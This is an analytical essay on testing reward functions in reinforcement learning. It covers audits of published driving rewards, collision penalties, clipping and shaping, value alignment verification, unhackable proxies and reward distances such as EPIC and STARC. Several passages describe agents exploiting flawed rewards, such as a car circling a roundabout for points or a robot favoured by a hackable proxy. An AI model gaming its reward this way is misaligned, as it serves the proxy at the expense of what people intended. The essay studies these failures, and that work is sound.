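Crash records don't give a single standard. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco. In the intersection reward, matching the first figure takes a penalty of about 72 million, and matching the second takes about 2.2 million. A standard per crossing would be fairer, because a 20-metre turn across traffic is riskier than an average 20 metres of road. Still, a collision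 every 110 metres is unacceptable by any of these figures. The doubts about expected utility and the right benchmark matter for borderline reward functions, but they don't change the conclusion here.

Some attitudes to risk cannot be written as a penalty. For example, stakeholders might want the fastest policy whose chance of a crash is at most 1 in 100,000. Expected return cannot reproduce that rule, because with any finite penalty, a large enough gain in speed can make up for a slightly higher risk. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines a broader kind of objective that can include the threshold, because it assigns a number to the whole probability distribution over trajectories instead of averaging the numbers for each trajectory.

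### Heavy penalties and cars that never move

The usual argument for small crash penalties is that if the penalty is too large, a car that crashes often early in training will learn to stay still and then learn nothing more about driving. For the intersection reward, the table gives the largest penalty at each crash rate for which going still scores higher than waiting.

| Runs that end in a crash | Largest penalty |
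|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 179 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,799 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 179,999 |

The best agent on this turn crashed once in 10,000 test runs. With a crash penalty of 180,000, its expected return would be about −17, and waiting would be the better policy. Waiting is the right choice for deployment, because one crash in 10,000 runs is one per 200 km, ten times the rate that the stakeholders in the example accept. But the penalty is useless for training, because the agent would have stopped driving long before it became this good.

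Designers still respond by keeping the penalty low. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, subtract 1 point for a collision on a route worth 100. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give 0.25 for each waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second the penalty is at most 2, the value of eight waypoints. Ignoring smaller terms, such as those for comfort, a car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes at that speed scores higher than one that never sets off.

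A car may also stand still for reasons other than the crash penalty. When Jaeger and colleagues trained an agent with the older Roach reward on batches of 1,024 samples instead of 256, it got stuck standing still on many routes, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2. They attribute this to the rewards for good position and orientation, which a stationary car can collect. Lowering the collision penalty would not have removed that incentive.

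Knox and colleagues accept that heavy penalties can stall learning but reject the conclusion that the reward function should be lenient. The right penalty for learning depends on how well the agent drives at the moment, as the table shows, and it has to rise as the agent improves. To leave the task itself unchanged, they propose to fix the true penalty at the level people want and to add a separate shaping reward that cancels most of it at first:

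training reward for a crash = −P + (1 − β)P = −βP

P is the true penalty, and β starts near 0 and rises to 1. If P is 180,000, a designer could begin with an effective penalty of 10 and raise it each time the crash rate falls. Once β reaches 1, the shaping is gone and the agent trains on the reward function that passed the test. This process is shorter or unnecessary if the agent starts from a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one that imitates people.

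The proposal answers the objection in principle. It guarantees that the final ranking of policies is correct, but not that the algorithm will find a good policy. If β rises faster than the agent improves, the car still stops moving. Crashes also become too rare to learn from. Isele and colleagues trained their better agent on 250,000 simulated runs, and at one crash per 100,000 runs, only two or three of those would include a crash. Knox and colleagues did not test the idea in a training experiment, which they list as future work.

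Ending the run at a collision, as Jaeger and colleagues do, has part of the same effect without a schedule. An agent loses more reward in a crash as it gets better at driving, because a beginner would have crashed a moment later anyway, while a skilled agent halfway along the route would have earned another 50 points. But the loss can never exceed the value of one route plus the small penalty, which is far too little to enforce a standard of one collision in thousands of drives.

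### Algorithms that clip rewards

Even if a designer sets a large penalty, the learning algorithm can shrink it. Some algorithms *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. The deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, for example, limited every reward to between −1 and 1. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping to that range reduces the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

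The repaired intersection reward passes the test comfortably as written, but the agent trains on a version in which the penalty of 180,000 becomes 1, while the step cost and the reward for crossing stay the same. In that version, a crash returns −1.1, waiting −1 and a safe crossing 0.8. The indifference point drops from 0.99999 to 0.05, so going scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes fewer than 18 times for every safe crossing, which fails any reasonable standard of risk.

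Dividing every reward by 180,000 before training avoids the clipping and leaves the ranking intact. But a safe crossing then earns less than six millionths of a point, which may be too small for a neural network to learn from. Switching off the clipping exposes the algorithm to rare, enormous penalties, which can make learning unstable. In either case, the designer should recalculate the returns from the rewards the learner actually receives.

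## What an audit of published driving rewards found

The CARLA reward is one of 19 that Knox and colleagues examined. They included all 13 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics or machine learning venues when the survey began, and added six from respected venues more focused on autonomous driving.

Published papers seldom contain everything needed to compute a return, so the team "arbitrarily" chose ten of the 19 as focus papers and tried to reconstruct each task in full, mostly by writing to the authors. Knox reports in his lecture slides that nine of the ten papers omitted task details that the team could get only through this correspondence.

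Nine of the ten reward functions could be used to compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The other two, the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues and the LeTS-Drive reward, ranked the pair correctly but tolerated far too much risk.

Seven failures out of nine support the claim that the fault was common in this field, but they don't establish a precise rate. Even if the nine rewards had been drawn at random from a large literature, the result would fit a true failure rate anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent, and they were not drawn at random.

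### Steady pay against a single penalty

The table gives returns for five of the nine reward functions. Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote theirs for roads with traffic lights. Most of the figures come from the appendix of Knox and colleagues. The return for the crash in Jaritz and colleagues' racing game is half the return for a full lap, and the two limits for Wang and colleagues follow from their formula for a car that keeps to the desired speed.

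| Reward | Paid or charged along the way | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | +1 per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Jaritz (racing) | Speed in km/h, at every step | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Wang | Loss for missing the desired speed, gain for distance from other cars | above −50 | −3,711 | above 100 |
| Isele | −0.01 per step | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −0.1 per step and per change of speed | −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 |

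The three reward functions that fail either reward the car for moving or penalize it for standing still, at every step. The collision penalty applies only once, and it has to outweigh everything accumulated by then. The two that pass give no reward for progress, so a car that crashes has no accumulated progress reward to offset the penalty.

A fourth reward, from Min and colleagues (2019), also fails. It gives (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is the speed in km/h, and subtracts 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h the car earns 1 point per step, so only eleven steps at that speed outweigh the collision penalty.

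Two more of the seven fit the same pattern, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a later review of many of the same rewards. It lists the rewards of Chen and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues among those that use speed at each step as a stand-in for progress. The Chen reward also penalizes a speed of zero, which directly lowers the parked car's score. Liang and colleagues sensibly vary the collision penalty according to what the car hits, but their reward still ranks the crash above parking because the penalty is too small compared with the reward already accumulated from driving.

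Abouelazm and colleagues attribute much of the problem to adding the terms together, since a plain sum gives safety no priority over progress. The audit suggests that the problem is instead the size of the terms. Both rewards that pass the crash comparison are also sums, and a large enough penalty would correct the CARLA reward on any route of known length without changing its form.

Penalizing time does not remove the problem either. In an example from Abouelazm and colleagues, a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle scores higher by driving into it than by waiting a long time. The intersection reward avoids this only because of its time limit.

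### Hints mixed with outcomes

Many of these step-by-step rewards are hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping and that another two arguably did, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective when a paper does not discuss shaping. Their examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles and keeping a larger distance from them, and penalties for changing lanes.

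According to Knox's slides, eight of the ten focus papers used shaping, and none of the eight used a recognized method of safe shaping or discussed whether its shaping was safe. None explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one mentioned that it could do harm.

Without that separation, the reward for a hint can outweigh a penalty. Min and colleagues give 0.5 for each overtaking manoeuvre, so 21 of them outweigh a collision even if the car gets no reward for speed. Overtaking is presumably a way to arrive sooner, and nobody would accept a crash in exchange for more overtaking.

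### Compared with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with rough estimates of how far three groups of US drivers travel between collisions: drivers aged 50 to 60, drivers aged 16 to 17, and drunk drivers aged 16 to 17. None of the nine reward functions requires driving safer than the estimated level for the drunk teenagers. Seven, including the CARLA reward, have no valid indifference point.

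LeTS-Drive has the lowest collision rate of the nine at its indifference point, one every 1.02 km. That is about 2,000 times the rate for drunk teenage drivers, who have roughly one collision per 2,000 km. The intersection reward's indifference point, one collision every 0.11 km, is about 18,000 times their rate.

Distance is an awkward measure for LeTS-Drive because its car moves through crowds at walking pace. At its average speed of 1.35 metres per second, 1.02 km takes about 13 minutes. If the drunk teenager averages 50 km/h, 2,000 km takes 40 hours. The gap shrinks from a factor of 2,000 to about 190 when measured by time. Even if the estimate of the human rate were wrong by a factor of ten, the reward would still be far too tolerant.

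### How much depends on the assumptions

The returns are hand estimates based on assumed route lengths and speeds, and Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the qualitative result. This is nearly true for the reward function from Min and colleagues. At 60 km/h the car earns 0.5 per step and needs 21 steps to outweigh a crash, and at 44 km/h it needs 101. Only a car that never exceeds 40 km/h and never overtakes earns nothing, and then the crash ranks below parking. The faster drives are still enough to show the fault, since that takes only one counterexample. A separate objection is that speeds in the task range from 40 to 80 km/h, so the agent apparently could never stand still.

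The reward of Wang and colleagues is more sensitive to assumptions. A parked car returns −3,711 if the desired speed is assumed to stay at 60 km/h, which subtracts about 6,000 points. A desired speed near zero seems at least as natural for a parked car. Without that penalty, the car returns about +2,290, because it keeps collecting reward for its distance from other vehicles until time runs out.

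That is more than the return for crashing, so the reward now passes the comparison, and the count of crash reversals falls from seven of nine to six. But it is also more than the return for arriving safely, so the agent would do best never to set off, which is another clear reversal. The count therefore depends on an assumption in this case, but the reward is faulty either way.

The racing game is weaker evidence against the designers, because a player may well prefer a spoiled lap to sitting on the starting line. Knox marks it with an asterisk in his slides. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards fail, or five under the other reading of Wang and colleagues.

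Leaving out the discount factor, by contrast, cannot have created the reversals in which the parked car returns 0. Suppose the car earns rewards r₁, r₂, … that are never negative and then pays a penalty P at step T. If the undiscounted rewards add up to more than P, then for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T > γᵀ⁻¹P

because the penalty comes last and no earlier reward shrinks by more than it does. Here r_T is whatever the car earns on the final step apart from the penalty. Discounting can make a reward that passes fail, but it cannot rescue one that fails in this way.

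### From the reward to the road

The audited rewards come from research systems, not from cars on sale or carrying passengers. Knox and colleagues call the work excellent in many regards and write that they do not mean to condemn it. They also suggest that the same flaws are common in reinforcement learning outside driving, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is anecdotal.

The returns also do not show how the trained agents drove. The CARLA reward still ranks a safe arrival highest, so the reversal matters mainly when the car cannot reach its destination, as on sheet ice. A benchmark that counts arrivals and starts every run with a passable road would rarely create that situation, so an agent can score well on it even if its reward function fails the pairwise test.

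### Rewards published since

No later survey seems to have repeated the count, for driving or for any other field, so the figure of seven in nine rests on one audit. Abouelazm and colleagues come closest. They found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards and only one manual approach, the eight sanity checks, which they consider hard to apply. For example, they call it impractical to search by hand for unintended incentives in a domain as complex as driving. That objection applies to a search through all possible behaviour, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic.

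Their review doesn't report how many rewards pass or fail, but it lists nine publications whose rewards omit passenger comfort and so fail the check for missing attributes. It also covers several of the papers in the earlier audit, including CARLA, LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward, so it would not have been an independent sample. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts rewards for the CARLA simulator by purpose and by how often the agent receives them, but does not check how they rank whole drives. It includes a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would receive throughout the run.

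Some rewards published since the audit show the same pattern. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 for each unit of forward progress, 10 for arriving and −5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, a car that crashes after four metres scores higher than one that stays parked, and a crash halfway along a 1 km route returns at least 745.

Removing the reward for progress helps, but a drive with a collision can still rank too high if the penalty is small. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision, and nothing for progress. A car that crashes and never arrives has a return of −0.75, below the parked car's 0. However, the drive continues after a collision, so a car that hits another vehicle once and then reaches its goal has a return of 0.25 and ranks above the parked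 car.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0, the indifference point for pedestrians is a 15/40, or 0.375, chance of arriving. Based on these numbers alone, setting off would score higher than staying parked even if the car hit someone in six drives out of ten. The additional reward for progress raises the tolerated collision rate further. Safe reinforcement learning usually also controls risk through a separate cost or constraint, so the trained system may be much more cautious than its reward alone would make it. These examples are not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether such faults have become rarer.

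### Other fields

Reviews in medicine and energy describe rewards without testing how they rank trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* groups studies by algorithm and medical specialty. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes the usual reward for heating and cooling as a weighted sum of energy cost and departures from a comfortable temperature, with the ratio of the weights setting the balance between them. The equivalent of the parked car would be a heating system that stays off all winter, and a tester could check whether the energy saved outweighs the penalty for a freezing building.

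Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, compare rankings in insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and highway driving. They score each candidate reward by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matches that of a reference reward. The candidates were newly written by language models or learned from preferences. Because the study defines the reference as correct, it could not have found a fault in the reference. It found that giving a language model an extremely detailed description of the reference often produced a reward no better aligned than giving it no description.

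The closest thing to a second audit comes from robotics, though it used a different test. HumanoidBench is a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, each with its own published reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies trained for its walking and crawling tasks. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

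The hand-written policies come close to the pairwise test because they show, without any training, that behaviour nobody would call walking or crawling can earn a high reward. A full test would also compare their returns with that of a robot that walks normally. Only two people rated the videos, both study authors, but rocking in place is easy to tell apart from walking or crawling.

Another published robot reward shows a mismatch between return and success. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method with the highest return on a door-opening task from the Meta-World benchmark had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecisely designed reward. Both figures are averages over many runs, so a reader can't tell from them which pair of trajectories the reward misorders. A tester could look for such a pair by comparing the highest-scoring failed attempt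 with the lowest-scoring successful one.

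## What mathematics says about passing the test

Ranking one pair of trajectories in the wrong order is enough to refute a reward function, but a pass shows only that the function ranks one pair correctly, which a dangerous reward function can do as easily as a good one.

### What one pair leaves open

Take a reward function with two features. Progress is the share of the route completed, from 0 to 1, and collisions is the number of crashes:

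G = w₁ × progress + w₂ × collisions

With w₁ fixed at 1, the return is 1 for a safe arrival, 0 for a parked car and 0.5 + w₂ for a crash halfway. Comparing the last two checks only whether the crash ranks below the parked car, so any w₂ less than −0.5 passes, including −0.6 and −600,000.

With a crash penalty of −0.6, a crash halfway returns −0.1, so ten such crashes cancel one arrival. Driving therefore ranks above parking as long as the policy crashes fewer than ten times per arrival.

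Testing more pairs of single runs has limited value. Ranking a crash just before the destination below parking requires w₂ to be about −1 or lower. No other pair of single runs can require a lower w₂, because two runs never differ in progress by more than 1. Once w₂ is below −1, the run with fewer collisions always ranks higher, and progress matters only between runs with the same number of collisions. Weights of −1.1 and −1,000,000 therefore rank every pair of trajectories identically. But at −1.1, a run that crashes halfway returns only −0.6, so driving ranks above parking as long as there are fewer than five such crashes for every three arrivals.

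So a reward function can pass on every pair of trajectories and still favor reckless driving. To tell the two weights apart, the tester has to compare lotteries. Suppose people would rather leave the car parked than accept one crash in 100,000 drives. Then the total reward for 99,999 arrivals and one crash must be less than 0, so w₂ must be below −99,999.5. If the same people would accept one crash in a million drives, w₂ must be above −999,999.5. These two judgements fix the weight to within a factor of ten, which no ranking of single runs could do.

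### Each pair removes half the weights

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write the judgement that trajectory B is better than A as a condition on the weights:

w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

Here Φ lists the total of each feature along a trajectory, and the left-hand side is the same weighted sum of differences that Shi and Knox use to find weights. With two features, each choice of weights is a point on a plane. The condition divides the plane along a straight line, and all the weights on one side fail. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface that divides the space of weights into two half-spaces. The boundary always goes through the origin because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking.

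The weights that pass the test on several pairs lie where the half-spaces overlap, in a wedge with its point at the origin. No finite number of strict comparisons can shrink the wedge to a single line. If some weights pass every test, they pass each one by a margin, and a small enough change to them won't eliminate even the smallest margin, so every result stays the same.

The number of pairs passed means little by itself. If progress has a positive weight, a reward function that ranks a crash at the end of the route below parking must also rank every earlier crash below parking. So a tester could add a hundred earlier crashes to the test without ruling out any more weights.

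The same problem arises when an algorithm learns a reward function from human feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit all the feedback the *feasible set*. In their example, an agent travels along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a fictional user called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They generated six pieces of feedback that agree with these values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Under Alice's values, a policy of always steering right scores 0.39 higher than one of always steering left. Across the feasible set, this difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so some rewards that fit all the feedback rank the two policies the wrong way round.

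A tester can use the same calculation, which finds the smallest and largest gap between two policies over all the surviving rewards. If both gaps have the same sign, the answers so far settle which policy ranks higher; otherwise, the tester needs another comparison. Lazzati and Metelli recommend estimating the gap with the midpoint of the range, here 0.2, because it can be wrong by at most 0.82. They note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary surviving reward, and the gap it gives could be wrong by twice as much.

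### When a finite set of questions is enough

A finite test can sometimes certify the behaviour that the weights lead to, even though it cannot identify the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues describe a "driver's test" for agents, a short list of questions that shows whether an agent is aligned. They count an agent as aligned if every policy optimal under its own reward function is also optimal under the human's.

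The tester starts from the human's best policy. In each state s, some actions are optimal and the others are inferior. For each optimal action a and inferior action b, the tester works out which features the agent would expect to collect after each action if it followed the best policy from then on. The agent's weights w′ must then satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

If this holds in every state, no single departure from the human's best policy increases the return under the agent's reward function. By the policy improvement theorem, no combination of departures does either. Because the inequalities are strict, an agent that maximises this reward function never chooses an inferior action. A finite number of states and actions gives a finite number of inequalities, many of them redundant. Each comparison of trajectories that the agent answers correctly shows that its reward weights lie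 in a particular half-space. The tester needs enough comparisons for the overlap of these half-spaces to fit inside the region that the inequalities allow.

In one small grid world, two comparisons are enough to certify any agent. The human's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. One comparison checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

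The proof assumes that the human's reward function is known, that the agent acts optimally under its own, and that both are weighted sums of the same features. If the agent's reward function also includes a feature missing from the human's list, questions about the listed features may all fail to reveal it. The proof also needs the assumption of optimal behaviour. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can certify an agent if the tester can only watch it act. For example, a policy that picks a wrong action once in a thousand times has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 observations.

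The certificate also applies only to the environment for which the tester derived the questions. On a clear road, where a car can always avoid a crash, driving safely to the destination is the best policy for any positive weight on progress and any negative weight on collisions. A collision weight of −0.6 would therefore be certified there, even though it would lead the car to drive out onto sheet ice.

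Brown and colleagues prove one result that holds across all environments with the same states and the same true reward function. The tester builds two artificial environments. In almost every state, the agent can either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. The tester sets the odds for each state so that the human would narrowly prefer to stay in the first environment and to gamble in the second. An agent that makes the same choices must value each state almost as the human does, because the odds at which it is indifferent must lie between the two that were tested.

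This counts as two questions in the theorem, but each requires a complete policy, so a task with a million states needs about two million answers. The answers also have to be precise. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one under the true objective. To guarantee a regret of at most ε, the two rewards for each state must agree to within ε(1 − γ)/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, this tolerance is 0.5% of ε.

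In practice, people rarely know their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built approximate tests from preferences between trajectories in a driving simulator. When a computer answered in place of a human, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them used only six questions. In a small pilot with people's preferences, the test was 72 per cent accurate.

### Testing pairs at random

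A tester who does not know the true reward function can still draw n pairs at random from a large collection and ask people to judge them. If a share p of the pairs in the collection are reversals, the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If all 300 pairs tested pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs in the collection are reversals. The pairs must be independent random draws, so this estimate does not apply to hand-picked pairs.

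An agent in training searches for trajectories with high returns, whether or not they are in the tester's collection. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each step it moves forward. Its route takes ten steps and passes through a roundabout halfway. Each extra lap takes ten steps, and the run ends after at most 200 steps. The tester collects drives by careful people, who miss the exit once in a thousand times.

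When two of these drives differ in the number of laps, the one with more laps gets the higher return, although people would rather take the direct route. Such reversals occur in about 0.2 per cent of pairs, so a sample of 300 pairs has a 55 per cent chance of containing none. The tester then correctly concludes that fewer than 1 per cent of pairs are reversals. But the trained car never reaches its destination, because it circles the roundabout until time runs out and earns 200 points instead of 10.

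A sample of 1,500 pairs would probably have exposed this fault, because drives with a single extra lap already show it. A tester who thinks of circling needs only one pair to find it. Some faults appear only in extreme behaviour, so data from careful drivers does not reveal them.

### Low error with high regret

Measuring the error in points instead of counting reversals does not solve the problem. The drives in the roundabout collection earn an average of only about 0.01 unearned points, on a return of 10. We can work out what such a small average error guarantees. Let ε be the average error in return over the test drives, and let C be the largest factor by which any policy the agent might follow makes a particular drive more common than it is in the test data. The error in any such policy's expected return is then at most Cε. The policy that ranks highest under the faulty reward function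 can therefore fall short of the best one by

regret ≤ 2Cε

One Cε term allows for underrating the best policy, and the other for overrating the chosen one. If the agent drives much as the test drivers do, C is close to 1 and a small error guarantees a small regret. But a car that never leaves the roundabout misses the exit 20 times in a row, which the test drivers do with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. C is then 10⁶⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

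Skalse, Motwani and colleagues make the same objection in *STARC* (2023) to evaluating a learned reward function on a test set. The result holds only for the distribution the test data came from, and optimising the reward function necessarily changes that distribution. More test data of the same kind makes the estimate of ε more precise but does not change C.

### Reward functions that cannot be hacked

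In their earlier paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues asked when an agent can safely optimise a *proxy*, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair if no change of policy raises the proxy's expected return while lowering the true expected return. This amounts to passing the pairwise test on every pair of policies, except that a tie does not count as a failure.

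In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, because the proxy never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. An owner can therefore safely leave details out of the proxy only if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

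Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can choose at random what to clean. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, which is worth 1 point to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Another cleans the whole house one day in six and does nothing on other days, which is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner and 0.33 under the proxy. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, although the owner prefers the first.

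Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can pick a plan at the start and stick to it. An agent can then follow a policy that is best under both reward functions with probability λ, and one that is worst under both otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, this mixture passes through every possible value of either reward function. Any other policy therefore has the same value as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward function, and the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher value than the policy under one reward function and a lower value under the other. In the robot example, always cleaning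 the kitchen has α = 1/3 and β = 0, so the halfway mixture has λ = 1/6, which is the policy that cleans everything one day in six.

For policies that choose actions based only on the current state, the proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore sets a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions differ in any way that affects behaviour, some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both groups leave room for such changes.

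When the list of policies is finite, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. We can start from the true reward function and change the weights gradually until two policies that it ranks differently first tie. No pair has reversed at that point, so the proxy is unhackable, but the tie means it is not equivalent to the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that we can always choose a path for the weights on which the proxy still ranks some policies above others.

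This is a very high standard for a designer to meet. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say it is arguably too strict. It counts a tiny reversal between two harmless policies as much as one that ends in a crash. An agent may also never encounter the policies whose ranking is reversed, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily fail. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition by ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than a set amount. They also advise treating learned reward functions as training aids and validating the trained policy before deployment.

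### Distances between reward functions

A distance between two reward functions grades the disagreement. Gleave and colleagues call theirs EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step adjusts each reward function so that any potential-based shaping cancels out. The second calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over many transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state:

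distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 when they agree perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they disagree perfectly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the distance does not change if the designer multiplies a reward function by a positive number or adds a constant to it. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits the regret from optimising one reward function when the other is correct.

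EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so its sample can include a car that jumps from one end of the route to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses the environment's rules to choose next states, but one of its terms can still involve impossible transitions. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, three states always follow one another in a fixed loop, and two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between the two functions is above 0, even though they rank all policies the same.

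Their own distances, called STARC, remove everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One method takes any fixed policy, estimates its expected future return V from each state, and replaces the reward with the average of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the possible next states s′. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V by Φ, so the two changes cancel. The second step divides the result by its own size, so that the units drop out. The third measures how far apart the two results are.

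STARC distances guarantee that a small distance means a small regret. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

where U is a constant for the given environment and distance. The middle factor is the gap between the best and worst expected returns that any policy can achieve, so the bound limits the loss as a share of what is at stake. EPIC's bound depends instead on the size of the rewards over all transitions, which can be enormous even when the achievable returns barely differ. STARC distances also come with a similar lower bound, so a large distance means that some policies really are badly misordered. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors.

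A simplified version of the distance, for a single choice, shows what it adds to a pass result. Suppose the outcomes are arriving, staying parked and crashing. The true returns are 1, 0 and −100,000, and the tested reward function gives 1, 0 and −0.1. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so every pair passes. With parking fixed at 0, we divide each set of returns by its length as a vector and take half the distance between the results, which gives 0.67 out of a maximum of 1. The worst-case regret is 91 per cent of the full range, because the tested function gives the same score to staying parked as to a mix of ten crashes for each arrival.

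A middling distance between two reward functions does not show that they are similar. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost any two reward functions are nearly perpendicular, which means they have little to do with each other. The paper gives the distance in such cases as about 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is √2/2, or about 0.71.

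Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a STARC distance built with the same kind of norm. STARC's advantage is clear, but these are artificial tasks small enough to solve exactly. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0. For comparison, the estimate for the opposite reward function was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, so they can help choose between candidates, but a sampled value is not safe to use in the regret bound.

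All three distances need a correct reward function as a reference, so they are most useful in research, where an experimenter can hide a known reward function from a learning algorithm and measure how closely the algorithm recovers it. For a new task, people's judgements only narrow the correct function down to the feasible set. A designer could measure the distance from a candidate to the farthest reward function in that set, and a small distance would limit the regret whichever function was correct. But after a few comparisons of single runs, the set usually still contains reward functions with very different attitudes to risk, so the bound would be too loose to help.

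### Rankings that no reward function can produce

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no Markov reward function gives the right ranking. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on what happened earlier. We have so far assumed that a reward function with the right ranking exists, and for these tasks that assumption fails.

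Suppose a care robot should give a patient one dose of medicine a day, in the morning or in the evening, and the state contains only the time of day. People prefer that the robot skip the evening dose if it gave one in the morning, and give it otherwise. Skipping must therefore get a higher reward than giving in the first case and a lower one in the second. No reward for the evening step can satisfy both conditions, whatever the discount factor, because it does not depend on what happened in the morning. Abel and colleagues prove their result with the same pattern, in which an agent must choose each of two actions exactly once.

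Every reward function fails at least one pair in such a task, and adjusting the weights only changes which pairs fail. The designer has to change the state instead. If the state also records whether the patient has had today's dose, an ordinary reward function can express the task.

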